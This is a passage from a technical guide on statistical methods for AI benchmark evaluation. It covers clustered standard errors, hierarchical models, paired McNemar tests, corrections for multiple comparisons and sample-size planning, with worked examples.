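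On some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can eliminate μ_w without repeated runs. If the system answers a question with a single token and no prior reasoning, the evaluator can read the probability the system gave to the right answer. That probability is exactly pᵢ, which any finite number of runs can only estimate. This method doesn't work for models that reason before answering or agents that take many steps, so it no longer applies to most evaluations of leading systems.

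Temperature also limits how far Zhou and colleagues' figures apply. They set it to 0.3 where the provider allowed it, while studies of repeated attempts usually use 0.6 to 1.0. Repetition would probably help more at those higher temperatures, since μ_w should be larger, but they leave this question open.

### Standard errors for related cases

When cases come in groups of different sizes, the design effect formula is only approximate, and it is easier to work from the group totals. Suppose group g has n_g outcomes, of which k_g are passes. The *clustered standard error* is

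SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (k_g − n_g × p̂)²).

Each term compares the number of passes in a group with the number expected at the overall pass rate. The difference stays small when outcomes within the group are unrelated, because passes and failures largely offset each other, but it is large when the questions tend to pass or fail together. Miller writes the same quantity as the ordinary variance plus a sum over all pairs of questions in the same group.

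In the robot test, a task at the overall rate would have 6.1 successes. Four tasks are 3.9 above that, and the laundry task is 6.1 below. If the other 21 successes are spread as evenly as possible over the remaining tasks, the squared differences add up to 117, and the clustered standard error is √117/100, or 10.8 points. Multiplying by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of groups, corrects a bias that matters when G is small and raises the standard error to 11.4 points.

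Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on benchmarks with related questions. DROP and RACE-H are reading-comprehension tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from Miller's ratios. The values of ρ are rough because the number of questions per passage varies within the reading tests.

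| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective number of questions | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.1 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is far smaller. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

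Some evaluations have groups inside groups, such as several runs of each question and several questions on each passage. The formula then uses only the largest groups, here the passages. The passage totals already reflect whatever the runs of a question have in common, so a separate correction for the runs would be a mistake.

The groups should be units that a repetition of the evaluation would draw afresh. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) treated each combination of subject and difficulty in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 as a group and found a high ρ of 0.40. The design effect predicted quite well how much scores varied when each draw took its problems from only 12 of the 35 combinations. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. A team that always uses the same mix should therefore not widen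 its interval to account for differences between subjects, such as algebra being easier than geometry.

### When there are only a few groups

Qiu's main experiment shows how severe the effect of concentration can be. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark of school mathematics in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small open-weight model answer the problems many times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and compared each set's score with the score for the whole pool. Qiu varied only the number of templates per set, keeping the mix of difficulty the same.

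| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was between 13 and 14 points wide in every row, although the scores varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. A developer who tested two versions of a model on separate sets of 100 problems from ten templates could see a ten-point gap between the versions by chance.

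The last column is for the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole templates instead of single problems. It does much better, but with ten templates its intervals still contain the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu found lower coverage on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects. Coverage was 53% for 40 tasks from two projects and 0% for 40 tasks from a single project.

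When there is only one project, its pass rate is the overall pass rate, so the difference in the clustered formula is exactly zero, and so is the standard error for variation between projects. The bootstrap has the same problem because every resample contains the same project. With two projects, the estimate of the variation depends on a single difference, so the interval is far too short if the projects happen to be about equally hard.

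This reduces coverage by an amount one can calculate when the groups are equal in size and their pass rates follow a normal distribution. The table gives the coverage of p̂ ± 1.96 clustered standard errors without the correction for small G. It also gives the multiplier that restores 95% coverage with the correction, which comes from the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Groups | Coverage with 1.96 | Multiplier for 95% coverage |
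|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.7 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 |

The larger multiplier corrects the interval without widening it much when there are ten or more groups, but with only two groups the corrected interval is too wide to be useful, though still valid. If two projects' pass rates differ by 20 points, for example, the interval covers the whole range from 0% to 100%.

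### Taking the correlation from earlier results

If an evaluation has too few groups to estimate ρ, evaluators can estimate it from other data. Qiu did this, then multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with templates from 15 other source questions gave ρ = 0.74. For ten variants per template, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. This raises the ordinary standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the actual 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated sets rose to between 93% and 98%.

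On SWE-bench Verified, the pilot needed no new runs, because the results of earlier systems on every task are public. Qiu picked ten of these systems at random and used their ρ to widen the intervals for 119 others. Coverage was 94% to 95%, even for 40 tasks from a single project. The correlation was only about 0.04, far lower than for the maths templates, but with 20 tasks per project, 40 tasks gave only about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

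A borrowed value of ρ suits a typical system but may be wrong for an unusual one, because ρ depends on both the system and the benchmark. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. For groups of 20, those values give multipliers of 1.06 and 1.55. Qiu suggests that the pilot include at least 15 groups, because smaller pilots gave unreliable predictions on the maths problems. The correction also failed for a different measure, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

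The same information helps in choosing a subset before the evaluation. By Qiu's calculation, a team with 100 maths problems can keep the standard deviation to at most 4 points by using two variants from each of 50 templates. With 20 templates, doubling the variants of each from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only 2%. When the subset uses a large share of the available groups, the prediction also needs a finite-population correction for groups. Without one, Qiu's predictions were off by 13% to 35%. On SWE-bench, drawing five tasks from each of eight projects gave slightly less variation than drawing 40 random tasks, because the sample included eight of the only ten projects large enough to draw from.

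### Hierarchical and mixed models

A clustered standard error measures the variation between groups without assuming that it follows a particular distribution. The alternative is to assume one, which can make up for having few groups if the assumption is roughly right.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the simplest version by simulating small evaluations in which each group has its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. The correlation within groups was often high, with ρ above 0.59 in half of the simulations. Both ordinary normal intervals and the clustered intervals that Miller recommends had too little coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that used the grouped model had the right coverage at every size.

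Their Bayesian method takes few steps:

1. Draw many pairs of an overall rate and a degree of similarity within groups from a prior.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of passes in every group. This probability has a known formula, the *beta-binomial* distribution.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights and take the middle 95% of the overall rates.

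The simulation design favours the Bayesian intervals, as it did for independent cases, but they generally still did no worse than the normal intervals when the true rates came from other distributions. This is a reasonable argument for using Bayesian intervals when there are few groups, though when there are very few, their width will depend largely on the prior for the similarity within groups.

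Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, build larger models for evaluations with several levels, such as runs within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within domains. Their framework, HiBayES, works on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where effects can be added without taking a probability outside the range from 0 to 1. The parameters for similar groups come from a common distribution. This leads to *partial pooling*, in which each group's estimate moves towards the average of all groups, most strongly where the group has little data. A subject with eight questions then gets a usable estimate, because the results for other subjects help to show which values are plausible.

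HiBayES also lets the evaluator check the form of the model. For the GAIA tasks, which systems mostly passed on every run or failed on every run, a beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial one. This approach takes more work and leaves more room for error, because the evaluator has to choose priors, simulate from them to check that they imply sensible scores, and confirm that the fitting algorithm has converged.

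One of the paper's examples shows why the priors need attention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain pass rate over all the questions is about 78%, while the overall estimate from HiBayES lies midway between the two domains. The two figures estimate different true rates, because the HiBayES estimate gives each domain equal weight. The example also has only two domains from which to estimate how much domains differ. Its prior put the standard deviation between domains below about 5 percentage points, but the two pass rates were 37 points apart. Luettgau and colleagues say the framework gives reliable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but nobody knows the true rates in their examples, so the examples can't show how often the intervals contain the true rate.

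Keller and colleagues at NIST use *generalized linear mixed models*, which are close relatives. A basic one for a set of systems and cases is

log-odds that system j passes case i = aⱼ + bᵢ,

where aⱼ is the level of the system and bᵢ the easiness of the case. The model treats the bᵢ as draws from a normal distribution. Besides shortening the intervals for the population rate, the fitted model produces estimates of how hard each question is, which can reveal faulty ones. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates had only a weak relationship with the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

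A mixed model also splits the variance into variation between questions and variation between runs of the same question. NIST's results show that this split can be very different for two tests with the same average. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On questions about simple data tables, the models were fairly consistent from run to run but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, their results varied more from run to run and less from question to question. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the fallacies, and extra questions for the tables.

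The narrower intervals are valid only if the model fits. According to NIST, the models give estimates similar to the plain average when they are well specified, and they offer some ways to check their assumptions. A normal distribution for bᵢ is questionable if nearly all cases are either trivial or impossible. The pass rate is the average over all cases, which can differ from the probability of passing a case of average difficulty. For example, if a system has log-odds of 2 on the average case and the standard deviation of bᵢ is 2, it passes the average case 88% of the time, but its population rate is just under 78%.

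For a single pass rate with 20 or more groups, the clustered standard error is the better choice because it needs fewer assumptions and anyone can recompute it. The models are worth the extra work when there are fewer than 20 groups, or when the evaluator wants estimates for many small categories at once.

### From grouped outcomes to an interval

1. Label every outcome with the largest unit that a repetition would draw afresh, such as the passage, template, project or task. If the cases are unrelated and the evaluator simply ran each one several times, the case is the group.
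2. For the fixed-benchmark rate, run each case at least twice and use p̂ ± 1.96 × √(μ_w/(NR)). In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, this interval had 91% to 95% coverage with five runs. Pooling the runs is a safe but wide substitute.
3. For the population rate with ten or more groups, compute the clustered standard error with the factor √(G/(G − 1)). Then find the effective number of outcomes, p̂(1 − p̂)/SE², and use n itself if that is smaller. Survey statisticians put this number into the usual formulas in place of n. In Wilson's formula, replace 1.96 by the multiplier for the number of groups. For the robot test this gives 36% to 82% if the 21 successes are spread evenly, and a wider interval otherwise.
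4. With fewer than ten groups, take ρ from earlier systems on the same benchmark or from a pilot with at least 15 groups, and divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If neither exists, fit the beta-binomial model and state its priors, or limit the claim to the groups in the test.
5. If every outcome is a pass or every outcome is a failure, use the number of groups as n for the population rate.
6. If the interval is too wide, compare σ_b² with μ_w/R before spending more. When σ_b² is the larger of the two, as it was for every model in the coding study, the money should go to new groups.

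## Testing a pass rate against a threshold or another system

Many evaluations end in a decision, such as whether a system is reliable enough to release or whether a new version is better than the old one. A hypothesis test is a rule for making such a decision from the scores, with a known limit on how often chance will cause a particular kind of mistake.

Suppose a developer will release a system only if its true pass rate is above 90%, and the system passes 93 of 100 independent cases. The *null hypothesis* is that the true rate is 90% or lower. If the rate were exactly 90%, the system would pass 93 or more cases 20.6% of the time, and less often if the rate were lower. The p-value is therefore 0.206. In general, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions hold.

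The developer rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the *significance level*, usually 5%. Greenland and colleagues stress that people often confuse the two. The developer fixes the significance level before the test and calculates the p-value from the data.

| Passes out of 100 | p-value against "90% or lower" | One-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0.206 | 87.3% |
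| 94 | 0.117 | 88.5% |
| 95 | 0.058 | 89.8% |
| 96 | 0.024 | 91.1% |

93 passes are not enough to conclude that the true rate is above 90%; the developer would need 96. The last column leads to the same decisions, because the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is above 90% exactly when the p-value is below 5%. Someone who has only a two-sided interval should use a 90% one for this comparison, since it allows a 5% chance of error on each side.

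A score of 93 doesn't show that the rate is 90% or lower either. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is above 90% is about 80%, so the probability of the null hypothesis is about 20%. That happens to be close to the p-value, but a different prior would change this probability without changing the p-value.

The p-value also depends on the assumption that the cases are independent. If the 100 cases came in related groups with a design effect of 2, they would provide about as much information as 50 independent cases. A score of 96% would then have a p-value of about 0.11 instead of 0.024.

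### Who has to prove what

The developer in this example has to show that the system is good enough. A different release rule might block the system only if the test shows that its true rate is below 90%, which would allow it to pass with a much lower score.

| Cases | Lowest score that shows a rate above 90% | Lowest score that doesn't show a rate below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 16 (80%) |
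| 100 | 96 (96%) | 85 (85%) |
| 1,000 | 916 (91.6%) | 884 (88.4%) |

Under the lenient rule, a developer benefits from testing less. A system with a true rate of 80% has a 63% chance of clearing it with 20 cases but only a 13% chance with 100. Under the strict rule, 20 cases are never enough, because a system with a true rate of 90% has a 12% chance of passing all 20. Even with 100 cases, a system with a true rate of 95% fails the strict rule more often than not.

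For a safety requirement, the strict rule seems clearly right, since a weak test should not count in favour of release. The lenient rule makes sense as an alarm for detecting whether a system already known to be good has got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to test language models that engineers have made more efficient, often by storing their numbers with fewer digits. The null hypothesis is that the modified model is as accurate as the original, and the test flags the model only if the data show a loss of accuracy.

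A version may be worse than the original even if the test does not detect a drop. One compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.20 points below the original on about 20,000 questions, with p-values of 0.06 to 0.11. The 95% upper bound on its loss is about 0.4 points. Whether that is good enough depends on how large a loss the developer can accept. If the limit is one point, the developer could make "the loss is one point or more" the null hypothesis, and this version would comfortably pass. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The developer has to choose the acceptable loss before seeing the results.

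### Two systems on separate cases

Suppose system A passes 160 of 200 cases and system B passes 170 of 200. If these were separate sets of cases, the two scores would be independent and their variances would add:

SE of the difference = √(p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)/n_B).

This gives a standard error of 3.8 points, so the observed difference of 5 points is 1.32 standard errors from zero. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 19% of the time, so p ≈ 0.19. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points and contains zero, which matches the test result.

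This interval has the same weaknesses as the Wald interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its coverage for two independent systems was far too low in small evaluations. They recommend drawing pairs of rates from the two Beta posteriors and taking the middle 95% of the differences. They also mention a method by Newcombe that combines the two Wilson intervals. Newcombe's method gives −2.5 to 12.4 points for A and B, so the choice of method hardly matters with 200 cases.

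### Two systems on the same cases

Evaluators usually give both systems the same cases. They can then see what each system did on each case:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 155 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 15 | 25 |

The systems got the same result on 180 cases, so those cases give no evidence about which is better. The other 20 are the *discordant* cases, which one system passed and the other failed. If A and B have the same true rate, each is equally likely to be the one that passed a discordant case, but B passed 15 of the 20. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947.

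A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses 2.07% of the time. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in A's favour gives p ≈ 0.041, the p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test. The difference is now significant at the 5% level, although the two scores are the same as before.

The exact version is too strict because the number of heads must be a whole number. The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed result. The chance of exactly 15 heads is 1.48%, so the one-sided probability falls from 2.07% to 1.33%, and doubling it gives p ≈ 0.027. In SciPy this is `binomtest(15, 20).pvalue - binom.pmf(15, 20, 0.5)`. If the discordant cases split evenly, the mid-p value is instead 1 minus half the second term.

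One can also use a normal approximation, dividing the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum and comparing the result with the normal distribution. Here the result is 10/√20 = 2.24. Some textbooks first subtract 1 from the difference as a continuity correction.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each version of the test would wrongly find a difference at the 5% level. It covers 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and similarity within pairs.

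| Version of McNemar's test | p-value for A and B | Average rate of false findings | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.041 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.027 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Normal approximation | 0.025 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| With continuity correction | 0.044 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

A test whose false-positive rate is usually well below the intended 5% misses more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions in any situation, but both are still in use. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, applies the continuity correction, and Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test. The choice of version makes almost no difference with the 2,000 or so discordant cases in some of their comparisons, but it can change the conclusion when there are only 20.

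The mid-p version also has the advantage of a Bayesian interpretation. With a uniform prior for the share of disagreements that B would win, the posterior probability that this share is below one half is exactly the one-sided mid-p value, here 1.3%. Given that prior, B is therefore better with 98.7% probability. Bowyer and colleagues consider such statements a main benefit of Bayesian methods, because a p-value alone doesn't usually support them.

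### Why pairing helps

When two systems run on the same cases, the variance of the difference is

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)/n.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. A sample with unusually many hard cases then lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels in the difference. For A and B, the standard error falls from 3.8 to 2.2 points. With separate cases, the evaluator would need about 590 per system for the same precision, instead of 200 shared ones.

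If two systems' results have equal variances and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. (With r = 0.5, Miller's formula halves the variance, although his example says it falls by a third.) Pairing helps most when the systems are nearly the same. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that stores its short-term memory of the text less precisely. The two disagreed on 9% of about 25,000 questions, and the less precise version scored 0.79 points lower. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the loss was more than four standard errors. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.44 points, which makes the loss less than two standard errors.

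When Kübler and colleagues reran the original model with identical settings at temperature 0, rounding errors in the hardware changed the result on 1.3% of the questions. These changes went in both directions about equally, so the test did not flag them. The number of changed results is a poor sign of damage. Another compressed version of the same model changed the result on 8.7% of the questions, nearly as many as the version with the 0.79-point loss, but its accuracy did not fall.

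A paired test normally needs both systems' results on every case. Publications often give only the totals, but these are sometimes enough to tell whether a difference is significant. In the physics test with web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. If Opus also failed the problem that Astra failed, the discordant cases split 3 to 0, and otherwise they split 4 to 1. The mid-p value is 0.13 for the first split and 0.22 for the second, so the difference isn't significant either way. With fewer than five discordant cases, no split can be significant at the 5% level.

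For Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 34 and 27 problems, the totals are not enough. If Gemini solved everything that DeepSeek's model solved, the split is 7 to 0 and p ≈ 0.008. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, the split is 23 to 16 and p ≈ 0.27. A reader who knows the standard errors and the correlation r can still work out the paired result from

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

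and Miller recommends publishing r for this reason.

### Overlapping intervals

The paired test finds a significant difference between A and B even though their Wilson intervals, 73.9% to 85.0% for A and 79.4% to 89.3% for B, overlap by more than five points. Readers often compare two scores by checking whether their intervals overlap, which would miss this difference.

Even without pairing, the overlap of two confidence intervals is a poor guide to whether the true rates differ. Two 95% Wald intervals of equal width just touch when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference between independent scores is only √2 times that of one score, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Requiring that the intervals not overlap amounts to testing at a level of about 0.6%, or an even stricter level if the scores are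 positively correlated.

*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to interpreting household health surveys, points out that confidence intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference. But a difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap. The review by Lytsy and colleagues includes a survey of 473 published authors in psychology, neuroscience and medicine, which found that even experienced researchers mistakenly assume overlap rules out a significant difference. An evaluator who wants to compare systems should therefore plot an interval for the difference.

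### Intervals for a paired difference

The normal approximation gives 0.7 to 9.3 points for B's lead over A. The Bonett–Price interval improves on it by adding one imaginary discordant case in each direction, in the same spirit as the additions that repair the Wald interval for one score. With b cases passed only by A and c passed only by B, let

u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2).

The interval is then

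(v − u) ± 1.96 × √((u + v − (v − u)²)/(n + 2)).

For A and B, this gives 0.5 to 9.5 points. Arawjo recommends this interval, together with the mid-p test, for small evaluations that compare two systems on the same pass/fail cases. The evidence comes from simulations like those for single scores, using both synthetic results and samples from real benchmarks. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

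| Method | Synthetic, 15 cases | Synthetic, 100 cases | Real, 15 cases | Real, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Best of five bootstraps | 68.4% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Paired Bayesian (Bowyer and colleagues) | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

None of the five kinds of bootstrap reached 95% coverage on the synthetic data, even with 100 cases, though all of them came close on real data at that size. The synthetic data are deliberately harsh and include pairs of systems in which nearly all the disagreements favour the same system. A small sample from such a pair may contain few disagreements or none. The synthetic results still matter because disagreements can be this one-sided in practice, when a new version fixes some failures and causes no new ones.

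May and Johnson's interval was narrower than Bonett–Price, and its average coverage was closer to 95%. Arawjo rejected it because its coverage dropped to 80% in the worst setting, while Bonett–Price's never fell below 90%. Bowyer and colleagues had found that Bayesian intervals worked for small paired comparisons, while the two alternatives they tried, the normal approximation and the bootstrap, did not. Bonett–Price did slightly better than their Bayesian method in the worst case and needs no simulation.

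In the same study, the mid-p test detected a real difference 33% of the time and the exact test 28%. The mid-p test's rate of false findings reached 8.7% in one setting on real data, which seems to conflict with Fagerland and colleagues' maximum of 4.95%. But Arawjo simulated each setting only 300 times, and the highest of many such estimates will be too high by chance.

All these methods assume that the cases are independent and that each system ran once on each. If they come in groups, one first computes the difference for each case, which is 1, 0 or −1. The clustered standard error then applies to these differences:

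SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (D_g − n_g × d)²),

where D_g is the sum of the differences in group g and d is the average difference over all the cases. If ten of B's 15 wins were questions about one passage, this standard error would be larger and B's lead less certain. With repeated runs, one takes the difference between the two systems' average results on each case and treats these differences as the data.

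These standard errors are for the population rate. To make a claim about these 200 cases only, the evaluator needs repeated runs of both systems. The variance of the difference between their pass rates is then the sum of their run-to-run variances.

### The best of many scores

Suppose ten systems all have a true rate of 80%, and each runs on its own 100 cases. The highest of the ten scores will be about 86% on average, and the lowest about 74%. A reader of the ranking might conclude that the top system fails about half as often as the bottom one, even though the difference is entirely due to chance.

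The top system's interval doesn't correct for choosing the highest score. Wilson's interval lies entirely above the true rate in 2.5% of such tests for a system chosen in advance, but in 23% for whichever of the ten scores highest. The effect is smaller if the systems are tested on the same cases, because they share part of the luck. With a correlation of two thirds, like that between A and B, the best score averages between 83% and 84%. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new cases and report only the new score.

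The same problem affects developers who choose among prompts or versions of one system. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages and ran them all on 120 messages. In random samples of 20 messages, the highest-scoring prompt wasn't the best one 43% of the time. Corrected Bonett–Price intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples of that size, compared with 97% of samples of 80 messages.

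Ten systems also form 45 pairs, and the test of each pair can produce a false finding. If all ten are equally good, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level is about 63%. This chance is called the *family-wise error rate*, and several corrections keep it at 5% or below.

- The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons.
- Holm's method sorts the p-values first. With m comparisons, it multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and stops at the first one that ends up above 5%.
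- Shaffer's method works like Holm's but uses smaller multipliers where logic allows. With three systems, once the test has shown that two of them differ, at most one of the remaining pairs can be equal.
- The Romano–Wolf method resamples the cases to find out how the comparisons vary together. It can be less strict when they are strongly correlated, as they are on shared cases.
- The Šidák correction widens the intervals so that all of them contain the true differences in 95% of evaluations. For 45 comparisons, each interval becomes about 66% wider.

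*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) shows how correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. It compares models that choose a type of doctor from a patient's description of symptoms. On 546 descriptions, Gemini alone was right 17 times and Grok alone 6 times, which gives an exact p-value of 0.035. This was one of four comparisons, and Holm's method raises the p-value to 0.104, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

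Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals. For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf with 30 or more cases and Shaffer with fewer. Shaffer is also safer with any number of cases if one of the systems has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, which is common when strong models take an easy test. Using some correction matters more than which of these is used. On synthetic pass/fail data, Bonferroni singled out the truly best system 21.0% of the time, Holm 21.9%, and Shaffer and Romano–Wolf both 22.8%.

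A single comparison that the evaluator chose in advance needs no correction. Otherwise, the correction has to count every comparison made, including unpublished ones. If a developer tries ten versions and reports a test of the best one against the old model, the correct multiplier for the p-value is ten.

Comparisons over several benchmarks raise the same issue. Kübler and colleagues calculate three p-values for each compressed model. One pools the discordant cases from all the benchmarks, another uses the benchmark with the clearest drop, and the last combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. They flag the model if any of the three is below 5%, so the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 15%, and it was usually lower in their simulations. One version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall and had a pooled p-value of 0.21, but its other two p-values were about 0.013, which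 is still below 5% after multiplying by three to correct for the three tests. The loss may be real but confined to one type of task, which the pooled test is bad at detecting.

### Significant and important differences

A statistical test can miss a large difference when there are few cases, and with enough cases it will detect a difference too small to matter. The table shows three of the comparisons.

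| Comparison | Cases | Observed difference | Result at the 5% level | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, original and with less precise memory | 20,282 | 0.3 points | significant (one-sided) | 0.0 to 0.6 points |
| Systems B and A | 200 | 5 points | significant | 0.5 to 9.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in physics | 50 | 6 points | not significant | −4 to 16 points, or slightly narrower |

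The Llama result is probably a real loss of about three answers in a thousand. Most users would accept that for a cheaper model, and Kübler and colleagues say that a version with some loss can still be useful. The physics result leaves open whether Astra is far better than Opus or slightly worse. A reader told only that the first result was "significant" and the second "not significant" would draw the wrong conclusion from both. Whether a difference matters depends on how the interval compares with the smallest difference that would change the decision. If a developer would switch to B only for a gain of at least three points, the comparison of A and B is still undecided, because the interval includes values above and below three.

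The main argument for reporting intervals instead of p-values is that an interval shows the size of the difference and its uncertainty, as well as the result of the test. According to *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)*, the committee of medical journal editors has told authors since 1988 to give confidence intervals where possible and not to rely solely on p-values.

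People still misread intervals, however. Lytsy and colleagues found that intervals reduced some errors but that error rates remained high. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* reports that researchers treat an interval containing zero as proof of no effect, the same mistake people make with a large p-value.

P-values are still useful for applying a rule fixed in advance, such as a release threshold, or for correcting for many comparisons. Even then, the interval belongs next to the p-value. On the coding leaderboard where 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs of models were too close to separate, intervals for the differences would show which of those pairs are nearly equal and which need more cases.

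## Planning how many cases to run

The number of cases to run depends on the decision the result has to support. A hundred may be enough to check that a new version hasn't become much worse, while detecting a gain of one percentage point can take more than ten thousand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision, rather than the difference they hope to report.

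### Cases for a chosen margin

For a single pass rate, the evaluator chooses a margin of error E, which is half the width of the 95% interval. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to E and solving for n gives

n = z²p(1 − p)/E², with z = 1.96.

| Margin | Cases if p is 50% | Cases if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

The formula requires a value for p, the rate the evaluation is meant to estimate. A guess can come from the previous model's score on the same benchmark or from a pilot with a few dozen cases. Without either, 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest n. A pilot's estimate is uncertain, so it makes sense to add some cases to the calculated n. If an evaluator plans 385 cases expecting a 90% pass rate and the system passes only 80%, the margin of error is 4 points instead of 3.

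The formula comes from the normal approximation, so it is inaccurate for rates near 0% or 100% and for small n. For a rate of 99% and a margin of one point, it gives 381 cases, of which the system would fail about four. The lower end of Wilson's interval for 377 passes out of 381 is 97.3%, 1.6 points below the score.

Wilson's method calculates the standard error at the end of the interval, so the fix is to replace p in the formula with p − E for scores above 50% and with p + E for scores below 50%. The required number of cases then rises from 381 to 753 for 99% ± 1 point, and from 139 to 196 for 90% ± 5 points. If the system may not fail at all, the failure-free sample sizes given earlier are a better guide.

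### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Now suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one, which passes 80% of cases. If the new version's true rate is 85%, the number of cases needed to detect the improvement depends on the power the developer chooses, usually 80%. The *smallest detectable difference* of a test is the smallest true difference that it detects with the chosen power.

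A test at the 5% level finds a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around the true difference δ, so if δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test misses it half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

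δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE.

If each version runs on its own n cases, the squared standard error is [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.05² ≈ 903 cases per version,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. That makes 1,806 cases in all.

If both versions run on the same cases, the difference on each case is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is δ, and the average of its square is the share of discordant cases, q. The variance of the difference is therefore q − δ², and

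n = 7.85 × (q − δ²)/δ².

With 15% discordant cases this is 464 shared cases. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on q, still for 80% against 85%.

| Discordant cases | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (the new version only fixes failures) | 150 |
| 10% | 307 |
| 15% | 464 |
| 20% | 621 |
| 29% (the two results are unrelated) | 903 |

Systems A and B in the previous section had these pass rates and 10% discordant cases, but ran on only 200 cases. If those were the true rates, the test had a power of about 62%, so it had about a 38% chance of missing the significant difference it found. The best guess for q comes from an earlier pair of similar systems.

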